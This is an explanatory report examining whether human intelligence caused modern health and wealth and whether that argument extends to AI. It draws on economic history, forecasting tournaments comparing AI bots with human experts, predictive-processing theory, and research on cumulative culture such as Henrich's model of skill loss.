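# Does greater intelligence drive long-run human progress? The evidence from economic history and cognition research, and whether it extends to AI

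## The argument from intelligence to progress, and what its terms mean

The argument from intelligence to progress is that human intelligence produced modern health and wealth, so more intelligence would produce more of both. Over the last three centuries, people in the richer countries have become many times richer and now live about twice as long. If intelligence caused these gains, machines that think as well as people, or better, should extend them. Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do work which used to need human thought, give roughly this reason for building it.

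The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes this argument in *The World Needs More Intelligence*, a 2024 letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He defines intelligence as "the ability to apply skills and knowledge to make good decisions". He writes that people "getting smarter and more educated" has been a major driver of progress for centuries. He argues that skilled doctors and patient tutors are expensive because it costs so much to feed, raise and train a knowledgeable person, and that AI could make that kind of expertise cheap for everyone. Ng grants that intelligence isn't the only thing that matters, mentioning jobs, the sharing of wealth and the use of intelligence for evil purposes, but he still thinks society is much better off with more of it.

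The founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind had a more ambitious version. After Google bought the company in 2014, Demis Hassabis described their mission as to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". He repeated the formula to Fortune (2026), and IBTimes UK reported that he compared the project to the Apollo programme. All three founders (Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) also signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which states that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence" and that, with AI to magnify that intelligence, the end of disease and poverty is "not unfathomable".

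None of these people sets the argument out step by step. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Modern health and wealth are products of human intelligence.
2. When people have become more intelligent, progress has followed, so more intelligence tends to bring more progress.
3. Intelligence is scarce and expensive, and its scarcity is a main thing holding progress back.
4. AI will make intelligence cheap and plentiful.
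5. The intelligence that AI supplies is the same sort of thing as the intelligence in premises 1 to 3.
6. Therefore AI will bring a great deal more progress.

The 2015 signatories assert premise 1. Ng asserts premise 2 and implies premise 3 when writing about cost. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is more direct in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he writes that intelligence and energy "have been the fundamental limiters on human progress". Premise 5 usually goes unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. If "intelligence" means one thing in claims about history and another in claims about AI, the history isn't evidence about AI.

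### Three things called intelligence

The word "intelligence" covers at least three things. *Cognitive ability* is how well one person or system reasons, learns and solves new problems. *Cognitive labour* is the total amount of thinking applied to problems, which grows with the number of thinkers as well as their ability. *Useful knowledge*, a term from the economic historian Joel Mokyr, is what people know about nature and technique that lets them make or do things.

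Suppose a town has ten doctors. If ten equally able doctors move in, the town's cognitive labour doubles, but nobody is cleverer or knows a new cure. If the original ten instead receive a manual describing a treatment that works, useful knowledge rises while their ability and hours stay the same. If ten cleverer doctors replace them, ability and cognitive labour rise, but useful knowledge does not, because the new doctors learned from the same textbooks, with the same errors.

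Human history over the very long run looks more like the town that received the manual. In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation, Hassabis marvels that "with minds evolved for hunter-gathering" people invented the scientific method and went on to build telescopes, jets and computers. He means this as a tribute to how general the human brain is, but it also counts against a simple reading of premise 2. If the same brain architecture served for both hunting and building jets, a rise in inborn ability can't explain the difference between the two eras. (Schooling and better food may have raised people's working ability in recent generations, but that is separate from inborn ability.) The number of thinkers and the stock of knowledge both grew enormously in between.

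Ng's letter touches on all three meanings within a few lines. "Smarter" refers to ability, "more educated" refers at least partly to knowledge, and a cheap doctor for everyone would increase cognitive labour. In an earlier letter, *Why 8 Billion People on Earth Are Not Too Many*, he welcomed world population growth for the creativity and inventiveness it brings. That argument depends on the number of thinkers and doesn't require anyone to become cleverer.

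In an essay on the possible benefits of AI, the bloggers Rudolf and Florence make the same kind of argument and add a mechanism. They say that over the past few centuries, more people had more ideas, the ideas produced wealth, the wealth produced food, and the food allowed more people. That loop has broken because greater wealth no longer leads to more births, and world population will probably be shrinking by the end of this century. AI could restore the loop if wealth paid for the energy to run more AIs, and their ideas produced more wealth. This could work with AIs no more able than a good human researcher, provided there were enough of them.

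In the same essay, Rudolf and Florence warn against assuming that what intelligence does for individuals it also does for societies. They cite an estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in intelligence (roughly the step from an average person to one who outscores 84% of others) raises a person's odds of describing themselves as happy by 11%. They add that part of this gain is *positional*, because a clever applicant gets a place that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Positional gains cancel out when everyone becomes cleverer at once, but the rest of the gain, which comes from making better choices, need not.

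So premise 5 has to be checked separately for each meaning. A million copies of a system as good as an ordinary doctor would greatly increase cognitive labour without raising the best ability available. A single system better than every specialist would raise that ability. Useful knowledge grows only if either discovers something that works and that others can adopt.

### What counts as progress

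Economic historians mostly measure progress by income per person and life expectancy at birth. Income per person is the value of what a country produces in a year, adjusted for price changes and divided by the population. It leaves out how income is shared, unpaid work at home, leisure, and damage to the environment. It also captures the value of new goods poorly. Nathan Rothschild, a banker and one of the richest men in the world, died in 1836 of an infection from an abscess. A cheap course of antibiotics would probably cure it today, but none was available then at any price.

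Income is still a decent guide to how people feel about their lives. Across 142 countries, Rudolf and Florence report a correlation of 0.79 between life satisfaction and the logarithm of income per person, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of income counts equally, so an extra thousand dollars goes with a much smaller rise in satisfaction in a rich country than in a poor one. This correlation doesn't establish that higher income causes greater satisfaction.

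Life expectancy at birth is the average age at death of a newborn who faced this year's death rates at every age. To calculate it, statisticians imagine 100,000 newborns. They apply this year's death rate for infants to find how many reach their first birthday, apply the rate for one-year-olds to the survivors, and continue until nobody is left. Then they add up all the years lived and divide by 100,000. In symbols, if $q_x$ is the chance that someone aged $x$ dies before turning $x+1$, the number of survivors at each age follows from $l_{x+1} = l_x(1-q_x)$, and life expectancy is approximately

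$$e_0 \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{l_1 + l_2 + l_3 + \dots}{l_0}$$

where the half allows for the part of a year that people live, on average, in the year they die.

No generation lives its whole life under the death rates of a single year. People born in 1900 faced the infant death rate of 1900 but the old-age death rates of the 1970s, which were much lower than the old-age rates of 1900, so they lived longer on average than the life expectancy figure for 1900.

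Deaths in infancy lower life expectancy sharply because each one removes almost a whole lifetime from the average. If a quarter of children die at an average age of 1 and everyone else lives to 54 on average, life expectancy is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 54, or about 41. If only one child in twenty dies early and nothing else changes, it rises to about 51, even though adults live no longer than before. These numbers are invented, but they are close enough to nineteenth-century conditions to show that a life expectancy of 41 didn't mean people were old at 41. Life expectancy also doesn't measure illness and disability among the living, or the gap between rich and poor.

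These are the figures that any account of progress has to explain:

| Place | Date | Life expectancy at birth (years, approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| England | 1700 | 37 |
| England | 1820 | 41 |
| England | 1870 | 41 |
| England | 1900s | 50 |
| England | early 2020s | 81 |
| United States | 1900 | 47 |
| United States | 2024 | 79 |
| World | 2024 | 73 |

Demographers reconstructed the two oldest English figures from parish records of baptisms and burials, because the state began registering deaths only in 1837. A difference of a year or two in these figures therefore means little.

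The table shows no change in life expectancy in England between 1820 and 1870, even though Britain was the world's leading industrial country and its income per person grew by more than half. Life expectancy then roughly doubled in the century and a half after 1870. Whatever intelligence contributed, it evidently did not raise both measures together at a steady rate, and historians still dispute how much of the later rise in life expectancy to credit to knowledge, income or food.

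### Necessary, helpful, or the thing in short supply

The proponents also make causal claims of different strengths. The 2015 signatories describe human intelligence as a *necessary condition* for civilization. This is surely true, but it is equally true of language, farming and breathable air, and it doesn't imply that more of any of them would bring more progress. Ng calls smarter and better educated people "a major driver", which is a *contributing cause*, something that raises progress when it increases and other things stay the same. Altman's "limiters" are inputs whose scarcity sets the pace of progress *now*. That is the strongest of these claims and the one the conclusion about AI most needs. Which input is scarce can also change over time. If intelligence was the scarce input in 1700, it may not be today, and even if it is today, it might stop being so once AI has made it plentiful.

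A hypothetical drug company shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Its chemists propose 100 candidate drugs a year. Its clinic can test 5 of them, and on average one tested drug in ten works, so the company gets one working drug every two years. The chemists are necessary, since without candidates there would be nothing to test. Yet hiring twice as many chemists of the same quality would not increase output, because the clinic would still test only 5 of the 200 candidates. Output would double to one drug a year if the chemists were better at picking candidates, so that one tested drug in five worked, or if the clinic could test twice as many.

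In that company, adding cognitive labour would not increase output, while raising cognitive ability would help exactly as much as expanding the clinic. If the company had a huge clinic and only three chemists, adding labour would increase output. A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits output however much the other inputs increase. So the question of whether intelligence is the bottleneck may not have a single answer, even for one firm in one year.

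### Two models of growth

People who disagree about premise 3 often also disagree about how economies grow. Most opinions on growth fall between two simple models.

On the first model, individual cognitive ability is the main driver of economic and technical progress and by far its main limit. Tools matter mostly as products of able minds. It follows that once machines surpass people in enough cognitive skills, this limit disappears and the machines can improve themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good had a similar idea when, as Rudolf and Florence recall, he called AI the last invention that humanity ever needs to make. Some who favour this model expect the economy to double in months or even weeks. An economy that doubled every two months would be 64 times as large after a year, whereas at 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

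On the second model, ability is one important factor among many. Instruments, machine tools, energy, materials and transport also limit what people can do next. People build each generation of tools with the previous one, so technology has been improving itself for centuries, gradually and across the whole economy. Surpassing human ability would remove only one limit, so growth would continue at something like its recent pace. On this view, "intelligence" in the sense of being able to achieve many kinds of goals belongs largely to societies and their equipment, since no individual mind, however able, could have sent a spacecraft to the Moon.

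The second model fits the distant past better because, as Hassabis's example of hunter-gatherers suggests, ability changed little while everything else changed a lot. Its defenders also point out that computers have beaten people at arithmetic and memory since about 1950, yet economic growth has not surged. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and by only about 3% in the 2010s. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because slower population growth accounts for some of the decline. A defender of the first model can also reply that arithmetic was never the scarce skill, and that growth will take off when machines surpass people at planning, programming and research. We can't test that reply with growth rates from the 2010s, because no machine could do those things well then.

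Altman doesn't quite hold the first model. He names both intelligence and energy as limits, and writes that with both in abundance "we can theoretically have anything else", adding good governance in parentheses.

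## Prediction: how foreseeing consequences makes science and technology possible

Thinking can make people richer or healthier only if it changes what they do. A common account is that it does this by letting people foresee the consequences of their actions. For example, an engineer who can calculate whether a beam will hold doesn't have to learn by building bridges and losing one with each mistake.

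Some neuroscientists and AI researchers go further and hold that intelligence simply is prediction.

### The prediction loop

The theory starts from a loop. A system has a model of some part of the world, predicts what it will observe, compares the prediction with the observation, and corrects the model according to the error. With a single quantity to estimate, the correction is

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + K \times (\text{observation} - \text{old estimate})$$

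where $K$, between 0 and 1, depends on how reliable the observation is compared with the old estimate. Suppose you expect a parcel to weigh 4 kg and the scales show 6 kg. If your guess and the scales are equally reliable, $K$ is 0.5 and your new estimate is 5 kg. If the scales are better than your guess, so that $K$ is 0.8, it is 5.6 kg.

*Predictive processing* is the theory that brains work this way at every level. Higher levels of the brain send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower levels send back the errors. In 1999 the neuroscientists Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a small computer model of the visual cortex that worked like this and trained it on photographs of natural scenes. Some of its units came to behave like a known type of brain cell that responds to short lines but much less to longer ones. Long lines are common in natural scenes, so the higher level predicted them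 well and these units had little error to send back.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston generalized the idea to living things. Under his *free-energy principle*, an organism that stays alive behaves as if it were keeping its surprise low. The surprise of an observation is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the organism's model gave to it. The organism can keep surprise low by correcting the model or by acting to make the prediction come true. The philosopher Andy Clark applies the idea to experience, arguing that what we perceive is largely the brain's best guess. For instance, when people look into the hollow back of a mask, they usually see an ordinary face bulging towards them, presumably because they have seen thousands of faces and hardly any hollow ones.

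In *What is Intelligence?* (2025), the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas makes the broadest version of the claim, applying it to life and machines as well as brains. In the preface, which the think tank Antikythera published online, he defines intelligence as "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future". He traces the central idea to the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz in the 1860s. He argues that an organism can persist only by predicting and influencing its surroundings, and that every living thing is therefore intelligent to some degree.

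Language models are his main modern evidence. Developers train them to predict the next word of a text, and he writes that nobody expected this to produce "a real AI". It might do so because a system needs some geography to predict the next word after "the capital of Mongolia is", and some arithmetic to predict the last line of a worked sum. In a later chapter, Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, he treats farming, cities and industrial machinery as steps in which people, other species and machines combined into larger systems that predict better. He credits human inventions to such systems more than to individual minds.

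### Objections to the theory

One common objection is that the theory is too flexible to test. A supporter can explain a brain area's weak response to an expected sound by saying there was little error, and a strong response by saying that attention raised the weight on the error (the $K$ in the formula). Friston partly agrees, comparing the free-energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, a mathematical starting point that no experiment could refute by itself. Experiments can still refute individual models, including Rao and Ballard's, because these specify which cells should do what.

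Agüera y Arcas's definition has a similar problem. If bacteria have been intelligent for billions of years, intelligence in his sense can't explain why incomes took off in the last few centuries. The explanation would have to be some particular improvement in prediction.

Predicting is also different from explaining. Babylonian astronomers found that eclipses recur after about 18 years and 11 days, which let them predict when one might happen without knowing what caused it. People can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but holding the needle up won't prevent the storm. Technology depends on predicting what happens when someone intervenes, which requires knowing what causes what. A defender can reply that explanation is just prediction over a wider range of cases, including interventions. That seems reasonable, but it means that skill at forecasting events without intervening in them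 may be weak evidence of skill at inventing things.

Predicting is also different from wanting. A weather model, for example, predicts rain without any preference about it. If animals only minimised surprise, they would look for a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston answers that animals expect to be fed and warm, so hunger counts as a surprise. This answers the objection, but partly by relabelling wants as expectations.

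None of these objections matters much to the more modest claim that prediction is *useful*. How useful depends on the decision.

### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a farmer faces a 50% chance of rain. Planting early yields 100 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Planting late yields 50 either way. Without a forecast, both choices average 50.

Now give the farmer a forecast that is right with probability $q$, whether the season turns out wet or dry. Half the time it predicts rain. The farmer plants early, and rain comes with probability $q$, for an average yield of $100q$. The other half of the time it predicts a dry season, and the farmer plants late and gets 50. The overall average is

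$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100q) + \tfrac{1}{2}(50) = 50q + 25$$

That is 50 when $q$ is 0.5 (a coin toss), 65 when it is 0.8, and 75 when the forecast is perfect. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds half a unit, but better forecasts cannot take the farmer past 75, because in a dry year even someone who knows the weather exactly can only plant late. An irrigation channel that made early planting yield 100 every year would help the farmer more than a perfect forecast.

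A good forecast can also be worthless for a particular decision. If late planting yielded 90 instead of 50, the farmer should ignore any forecast less than 90% accurate, since planting early when the forecast favors it would yield less than 90 on average. Even a perfect forecast would then raise the average only from 90 to 95.

### What made human forecasters accurate

The best evidence on what makes people good at predicting world events comes from tournaments that a research agency of the US intelligence community ran between 2011 and 2015. Five university groups competed to answer questions such as whether navies would clash in the South China Sea. Members of the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, write in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that each group could use any methods it liked and that the most accurate group won.

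The organisers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores $(1-0.8)^2 = 0.04$, while someone who gives 80% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.64. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. (The tournament added up the squares for every possible answer, which doubles these numbers for a yes-or-no question.)

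*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. The people who did well early on mostly went on doing well, which luck alone wouldn't produce. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy. Scores on an abstract-reasoning test had a correlation with accuracy of a little over 0.2, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation between people. That probably understates the role of ability in the general population, because the volunteers were brighter and better informed than average.

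The project also randomly assigned people to training or no training, and to work alone or in teams. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that both training and teamwork improved accuracy. The training taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, and to average several estimates when they had them. It took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the four years. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year.

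The project then put the top 2% of forecasters, whom it called *superforecasters*, into elite teams, and they became even more accurate. This result is harder to interpret because the project didn't assign people to the elite teams at random. Talent, encouragement and capable teammates may all have contributed. But the experiments on training and teams show that people can get better at prediction without becoming more intelligent, by learning a method or sharing what they know.

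### AI systems against expert forecasters

Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities for future events, has run the most direct comparison of AI and expert human forecasters. It gives the same questions to AI forecasting programs ("bots") and ten of its professional forecasters ("Pros"), and hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It then compares the combined forecast of the ten best bots with that of the Pros. A score of 0 means the two were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

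| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the Pros? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability roughly 18% lower than the Pros did (say 57% instead of 70%). At −0.26, the difference is well under 1%.

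Metaculus reported that in spring 2026 the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the newest results, in which the difference between Pros and bots was far too small to distinguish from chance ($p$ = 0.935). The best individuals were still human, since four of the ten Pros beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the ten best bots. Adding weaker forecasters didn't help, which matters for anyone who expects the sheer quantity of machine thinking to produce progress.

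AI has also done well in open competition. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, changed his mind during that contest. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't take them as proof that AI and human forecasters are equal. He works with an AI forecasting company and thinks the machines' main advantage is speed. He says a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. In this report's terms, this speed is mostly a gain in cognitive labour.

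Results from a second benchmark, ForecastBench, are more disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. The newest models and the superforecasters have answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

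Another problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price on the questions it takes from prediction markets, where people bet on events. That price is already a good forecast, so a system could do well on these questions by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 human and AI forecasters and found that none beat the price they were shown, after correcting for the number of tests. The Metaculus comparison seems to be the better evidence, and it points to rough equality.

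All these contests test predictions of what will happen, while a government usually wants to know what will happen *if* it adopts some policy. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025, and that experts there told him AI still trailed the top superforecasters on them. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. A party may win an election *because* the economy is already bad, in which case its victory predicts a bad economy without causing one. The institute is studying this barometer problem with a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

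### How much of the future anyone could foresee

Even if AI has caught up with the best human forecasters, it may not go far past them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams of people with simple automated tools. They think trained humans are already close to the limit set by *irreducible error*, the part of an outcome that no predictor can foresee from the data available.

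The Brier score shows what such a limit looks like. Suppose the best possible use of the available data gives an event a probability $p$, and a forecaster says $f$. The forecaster's expected score is

$$(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Skill can reduce the first term to zero but can't change the second. If $p$ is 0.7, a perfect forecaster still scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 0.8 scores 0.22. Near the limit, being a much better forecaster therefore improves the score very little. Nobody knows $p$ for a real political event, so we can't directly measure how close people are to the limit.

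Some critics think events have already proved the prediction wrong. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists it among "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified" claims.

The Metaculus results don't support a claim that strong. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a tie, and the change from spring to summer 2026 was too small to count as a trend. But we would also see a tie if AI were on its way to surpassing human forecasters, and the bots closed nearly the whole gap in about a year. The questions also range well beyond geopolitics, to topics such as Tesla's deliveries. A decisive test would need AI systems to compete against strong human teams on political questions for several more seasons.

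People may not be near the limit of forecasting accuracy. The Good Judgment Project kept finding ways to make forecasters more accurate. Forecasters also make errors that lean in one direction. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, he says that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year. A single low forecast proves little, since 5% events sometimes happen, but forecasters can reduce an error that they keep making in the same direction.

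In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tried to estimate how much forecasting can still improve. He was responding to Daniel Reeves, co-author of a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film takings. Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues deliberately match their teams evenly. Compared with answering 50% to everything, skilled forecasters improved the Brier score by about 0.04 in sport but by 0.13 on Metaculus. Based on past advances in forecasting and chess, he guesses that when a market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, the best possible AI would give it 54% to 62% on average. He admits that these analogies are rough, but they suggest that AI could make forecasts usefully better than the market's, though still far from certain.

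*Chaos* is one reason why a limit exists at all. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this in 1961 when he restarted a simulation of the weather with the number 0.506 in place of 0.506127, and got completely different weather. If an error starts at size $\delta$ and grows at rate $\lambda$, it reaches a size $\Delta$ that ruins the forecast after a time

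$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Because a forecast's range grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, much better measurements extend it only a little. If errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless once its error has grown a thousandfold, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely adds less than a week, and another tenfold improvement adds the same again. A cleverer forecaster with the same measurements faces the same limit.

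In the real atmosphere, errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Meteorologists have usually put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks, but that limit may not be entirely firm. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched what had happened, and got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead. The method requires knowing the later weather, so forecasters can't use it in advance. The same adjustments improved a second AI model's forecasts much less, which suggests that they were partly compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

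Politics has no equations like those for the weather, so nobody can calculate how far ahead it can be predicted, but small accidents clearly matter there too. In 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped close to the man who then shot him. Nobody in 1913, however intelligent, could have foreseen that turn, though an able observer could have seen that a crisis in the Balkans might set off a European war.

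Much about chaotic systems is also predictable. We can safely say that July in London will be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the temperature on a given day next July. Engineers choose designs in which small differences shrink instead of growing. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without anyone forecasting the weather outside, much as the irrigation channel saves the farmer from predicting rain.

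## Communication: how shared knowledge builds up over generations

An engineer who calculates whether a beam will hold uses a formula and measurements of steel's strength that other people worked out over several centuries and wrote down. Anthropologists call this *cumulative culture*, meaning skills and knowledge that build up over generations until no individual could have invented them alone.

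Robert Boyd, Joseph Henrich and Peter Richerson, who study how cultures evolve, argue that people owe their success mainly to learning from one another and much less to reasoning things out for themselves. If they are right, the modern health and wealth credited to human intelligence came largely from useful knowledge and how people pass it on.

### Two explanations of human success

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning a bigger role. He thinks most animals have mental mechanisms suited to particular problems their ancestors faced, while humans evolved to reason about cause and effect in general. A hunter can therefore work out a new trap within days, but the prey would need many generations to evolve a defence. Pinker calls this way of life the *cognitive niche*.

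Pinker includes language and cooperation in the cognitive niche, so he doesn't deny that people learn from one another. The disagreement is about where working technology comes from. Pinker writes that inventions "arise by mental design" and that people test and refine them within their own lifetimes. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, reply that no individual is clever enough to design the technology that even the simplest foraging societies use.

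They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. The Inuit who lived there wore five layers of footwear. Women sewed the waterproof seams with needles finer than the thread. The Inuit burned seal fat in stone lamps because there was no firewood. The only wood for bows was driftwood, mostly spruce, so they lashed a web of sinew to the back of each bow to keep it from breaking.

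Sir John Franklin's expedition got stuck in the ice off King William Island in 1846, with two well-equipped ships and a large library. All of his men died, in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and survived. The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six. Even expert hunters might have failed to feed Franklin's crew.

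The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, since the people and the place stayed the same. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these tools but couldn't recreate them, and for about 40 years they could not hunt caribou or catch many of the fish in their own streams. Around 1862 some Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them to make the tools again. The Polar Inuit took them up at once, and their population, which had been falling, grew, although their intelligence had presumably not changed.

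Reasoning can even lead people to drop a useful practice. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and making it safe takes long soaking and toasting. Richerson and Boyd point out in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) that cyanide in amounts too small to taste can still do serious harm over years. Someone who skipped a step, tasted the result and felt fine would reasonably conclude that the step was unnecessary.

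### Experiments on apes, children and a wheel

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool. The social tasks involved copying a demonstrated solution, following a pointing finger or working out what someone was trying to do.

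| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | about 35% | about 35% |

Humans ran all the tests, which probably helped the children on the social tasks. The tie on physical tasks also holds only for toddlers, since adult humans are far better than chimpanzees at reasoning about causes. Still, the comparison shows that children are already much better than chimpanzees at learning from others at an age when their physical reasoning is about the same.

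Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) tested accumulation more directly. They gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. One of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage after 30 hours, and no capuchin had after 53. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children told each other what to do, copied each other and gave away some of their rewards, and those who received more of this help got further. The researchers did not assign the help at random, though, so part of the link may exist because able or popular children attracted more of it.

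An experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) suggests that a technology can improve over generations without people understanding it any better. They gave French students a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle, since closer weights make it easier to spin, and on how they are balanced, since an uneven arrangement can give it a push at the start. The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student. Average speeds rose from about 124 to about 146 metres per hour along the chains. But when the experimenters showed students pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, the fifth student in a chain did no better than the first.

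In other chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels were no faster and their understanding was no better. A student who inherited a theory about one of the two factors tended to explore that one and neglect the other.

The psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud (2020) object that this research underrates *technical reasoning*, the ability to work out what will happen when you push, cut or balance objects. People often have this understanding but can't put it into words or use it on a questionnaire. In 2021, Osiurak and other colleagues partly repeated the wheel experiment and found that understanding did improve along with the wheel.

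The original experiment also has a simpler problem. The students could change only four weights, so someone could find a good setting by trial and error. The experimenters had already done the hard part by designing the wheel. Blind trial and error would work much less well where most changes make a device useless.

Boyd and Richerson still give ability a role in their 2020 paper, which describes a population applying "relatively weak individual intelligence" to inventing and selecting ideas, generation after generation. In a computer model from *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026), ability also affected whether social learning took hold. It did so reliably only when the simulated individuals had an intermediate level of knowledge. When they knew too little, copying them wasn't worthwhile, and when they knew enough, they hardly needed to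 copy. So ability seems to be necessary for cumulative culture, but differences in ability explain little about why the Netsilik survived where Franklin's men starved.

### Henrich's model of gain and loss

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) worked out how a group could lose a skill even though everyone tries to learn it from the best person available. In his model, $z$ measures a person's skill, such as how straight they can make an arrow. Henrich (2006) explained in a reply that "skill" includes knowledge. Each of $N$ learners copies the most skilled person.

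When people copy a skill, the most common result falls short of the original by an amount $\alpha$. Results also vary, and $\beta$ measures their spread. Henrich assumes they follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side, so a few learners, through luck or a successful experiment, end up better than the person they copied.

The average of a Gumbel distribution is $0.577\beta$ above its most common value, so copying costs $\alpha - 0.577\beta$ on average. Choosing the best of $N$ people to copy has the opposite effect, because the best person is expected to be $\beta \ln N$ above the group's average. Putting the two together, the change in average skill per generation is

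$$\Delta \bar z = \beta \ln N - (\alpha - 0.577\beta) = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Skill grows only if this is positive, which requires

$$N > e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

To maintain the skill, the group needs about 616 learners if $\alpha/\beta$ is 7 and about 1,674 if it is 8. With fewer, each generation's best learner is usually worse than the last generation's best, and the skill decays.

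Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800:

| Change in average skill per generation | 4,000 learners | 800 learners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier skill ($\alpha$ = 7) | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| Harder skill ($\alpha$ = 8) | +0.87 | −0.74 |

The smaller group keeps slowly improving the easier skill while it loses the harder one. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities, so in his model neither the loss of a skill nor a simple toolkit is evidence of lower intelligence.

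Because $N$ enters through a logarithm, doubling the number of learners always adds the same amount, $0.69\beta$ per generation, whether a group grows from 800 to 1,600 or from 8 million to 16 million. How the rate of invention depends on population is a separate question. Making a skill easier to copy can have as large an effect. Good teaching or a written manual that cut $\alpha$ from 8 to 7 would let 616 people keep a skill that used to need 1,674. Joel Mokyr argues that the easier spread of technical knowledge played a large part in the start of modern growth.

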